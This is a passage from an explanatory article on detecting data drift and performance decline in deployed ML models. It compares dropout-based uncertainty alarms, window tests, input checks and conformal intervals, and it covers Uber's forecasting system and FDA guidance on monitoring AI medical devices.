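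They also tested the method on ten real datasets. The table gives results for five of them as a correlation between predicted and actual classes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Evenly spaced retraining and the input test had the same number of retrainings as dropout. Error tracking, which applies ADWIN to the network's actual mistakes, had no such limit.

| Dataset | No retraining | Evenly spaced | Input test | Dropout | Error tracking | Retrainings (dropout / error tracking) |
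|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, sudden changes | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.516 | 0.497 | 9 / 9 |
| Network attacks | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.964 | 0.984 | 20 / 61 |
| Gas sensors | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.484 | 0.480 | 39 / 49 |
| Electricity prices | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.471 | 13 / 45 |
| Rialto Bridge images | 0.534 | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.600 | 14 / 116 |

With equal numbers of retrainings, dropout gave the best predictions on nine of the ten datasets and tied with the input test on the tenth. Each retraining needs outcomes for 1% of the stream, so dropout used between 4% and 39% of the outcomes after the initial training, while error tracking needs all of them.

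The true drift times in the real datasets are unknown, so these results measure how good the predictions are after retraining, not how accurately drift is detected. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) object that better predictions do not prove that a detector found a drift, and that detectors which fire more often tend to do better simply because they trigger more retraining. The second objection has little force here because Baier and colleagues kept the number of retrainings equal. The advantage over evenly spaced retraining must therefore come from timing, but this does not show that the alarms corresponded to real drifts.

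A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023), combined ADWIN with five uncertainty methods on seven real datasets. The entropy of an ordinary network's single prediction did slightly better than dropout on five of them. Most of the benefit apparently came from tracking some measure of uncertainty over time, and little came from dropout's repeated passes. In another test, with a different sampling method, retraining at even intervals beat the uncertainty alarm on three datasets and tied with it on a fourth. ADWIN's sensitivity setting ranged from 0.1 on one dataset to 10⁻²⁰ on another, so a user cannot simply adopt a value that worked elsewhere.

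### Later window tests

Nguyen and colleagues tune their threshold without examples of known drift. They train a network with a Bayesian last layer and draw many small groups of held-out inputs. For each group, they sample several versions of the predictions, count how often each version disagrees with the average prediction, and record the highest disagreement. The threshold is a high quantile of these recorded values. After deployment, they repeat the calculation on a group of new inputs and compare the result with the threshold.

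The next table gives the share of harmful shifts that three methods detected from groups of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The shifted inputs were data from heart patients at other hospitals, newly collected photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from other hospitals.

| Method | Heart patients | New photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
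| Deep ensemble | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 |
| Distance from training features | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.40 / 0.89 |

The Bayesian layer was best on tissue slides, but its results on heart patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for groups of 50. Samples from the last layer mostly agreed with the average, so the researchers flattened the probabilities and drew a class at random from them. The score therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty as well as disagreement. The method raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, accuracy fell and the method raised alarms.

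*Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tests a drift detector based on disagreement between models retrained on deliberately flipped labels. With neural network ensembles, the method raised at most six false alarms per stream, while some input tests raised more than 100. It did much worse with decision trees, and several detectors that used the true outcomes found sudden drifts sooner.

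A moving average of uncertainty can also understate how much a classifier has degraded. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed a classifier trained on Telegram data from January. By May its error rate had risen from 13.4% to 34.6%, but its average uncertainty, measured as one minus the highest class probability, had risen only from 0.212 to 0.242. Between March and May the uncertainty fell slightly while the errors kept increasing. An alarm might well have sounded in February, but the later drop in uncertainty did not mean the classifier had recovered.

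### Uber's forecasting system

Uber, the ride-hailing company, was an early user of Monte Carlo dropout. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, describe a system that predicts the next day's completed trips in a city from the previous 28 days. An encoder network, trained to summarise a series well enough to continue it, condenses the 28 days into a short list of numbers. A second network combines this list with outside information such as holidays to make the forecast. Dropout stays on in both networks, so repeated passes give different forecasts. The system estimates the noise variance from forecast errors on held-out data and adds it to the variance of the forecasts across passes.

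Zhu and Laptev checked intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes over eight months in eight North American cities. The intervals contained 78.2% of outcomes with dropout only in the second network, 90.6% with dropout also in the encoder, and 95.2% with the noise term added. The researchers attribute the first increase to uncertainty about series unlike those in training. The coverage figures can't confirm this, because any extra variance raises coverage by widening the intervals. The holiday results are better evidence, because the uncertainty was by far the largest on New Year's Eve, usually the hardest day to predict.

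Uber used the intervals to monitor millions of internal metrics for outages, raising an alert when the observed value fell outside the 95% interval. On 100 metrics labelled by hand, the system caught all 17 anomalies, and 81% of its alerts were correct, which implies four false alerts. But anomalies made up 17% of this sample. If they made up 0.1% and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of alerts would be correct.

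Unlike an alarm on the spread, Uber's alarm is less likely to go off when the spread is wide, because the outcome can then be further from the prediction and still fall inside the interval. That is sensible on holidays, when an earlier system without uncertainty estimates had raised many false alerts. However, if an outage also made the recent inputs look strange, the interval would widen and the system might miss the outage. Uber's system also needs the outcome, which arrives within minutes for a server metric but only after the quarter has ended for GDP.

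### What to run beside the spread

A deep ensemble can reveal some of the mistakes that both methods repeat in every sample, but not those that all its members share. Checks on the inputs themselves cover variables that the network ignores. The simplest flags any value outside the range in the training data, and would have caught the clinical records with absurd values that made the dropout network more certain. Distance measures can also find new combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.9, and both are 1.5 standard deviations from their averages. Their Mahalanobis distance from the average, which takes the correlation into account, is 1.5 if they moved in the same direction and 6.7 if they moved in opposite directions. When the training data form two clusters, however, an input halfway between them may lie close to the overall average, so the distance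 to the nearest training inputs is a better measure. All these input checks also respond to harmless changes, as the input test of Baier and colleagues did.

Neither kind of monitor detects pure concept shift, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends uncertainty as a main indicator of reliability only assuming no such shift has occurred. Detecting this shift requires outcomes, but a small sample may be enough. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of 400 outcomes a day estimates its error rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Collecting these outcomes takes far less work than reviewing the 50,900 daily alarms in the earlier example.

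For classifiers, outcomes can reveal a decline before errors increase. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tracks one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.4 even though the prediction is still right. Computing the index requires the true class, so this is a form of error tracking despite the paper's title.

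Adaptive conformal intervals use outcomes to correct the width of the intervals. One version divides each past error by its spread, takes a high quantile of these ratios, and multiplies the next spread by it. The quantile depends on a working miss rate a, which changes after every outcome:

new a = old a + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers a by 0.018, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises a by 0.002. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10% however the data shift. Starting from a = 0.1, the share is guaranteed to be within 4.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 outcomes. After 44 quarters of GDP, that margin is still more than 100 percentage points, so the guarantee is empty. The method widens the intervals only after a miss, so it could not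 have helped in April 2020.

### The cost of repeated passes

Monte Carlo dropout adds almost no computation to training, but a prediction that uses 50 passes takes about 50 times as much computation as one that uses a single pass. Bayes by Backprop needs the same computation per prediction and has twice as many parameters to store. A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train but needs only five passes per prediction, so it can use less computation overall in a system that makes many predictions.

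For small networks, the extra computing time hardly matters. Zhu and Laptev report that a few hundred passes took less than ten milliseconds per metric. In the experiments of Winter and colleagues, training and prediction together took 6,821 seconds with an ordinary network, 7,339 with dropout and 100 passes, and 15,653 with an ensemble of three networks trained one after another. For a large language model, even ten passes require roughly ten times the computation of a single pass.

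There are two common ways to reduce computation. One is to use dropout only in the last layers, so that the system computes the earlier layers once per input, but last-layer dropout was less sensitive to new topics in the 2019 benchmark. The other is to use a quick check to select the inputs that need more passes. If it selects 5% of them for 50 extra passes, the average is 3.5 passes per input. However, the system never computes the spread across passes for unfamiliar inputs that the check misses.

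### What medical regulators ask for

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft guidance for medical devices that use AI. According to MedTech Dive, it recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device after it reaches the market, including changes in its inputs, such as a different patient population. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which covers products similar to existing ones, typically don't need such a plan. The agency may require one for new kinds of device or as a condition of premarket approval, the route for the riskiest products.

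A window test on the spread might detect a change in the patient population, and the manufacturer could run it without waiting for diagnoses. But the recommendation also covers changes in performance, and the spread is not enough to detect those.

The FDA placed a final version of the guidance on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its publication plans. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes another request for comments, in which the agency says that manufacturers mostly test their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests do not predict well how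 a device will behave once patients, clinical practice or inputs change. An alarm threshold that a manufacturer sets once, on held-out data from before the device went into use, has the same limitation.
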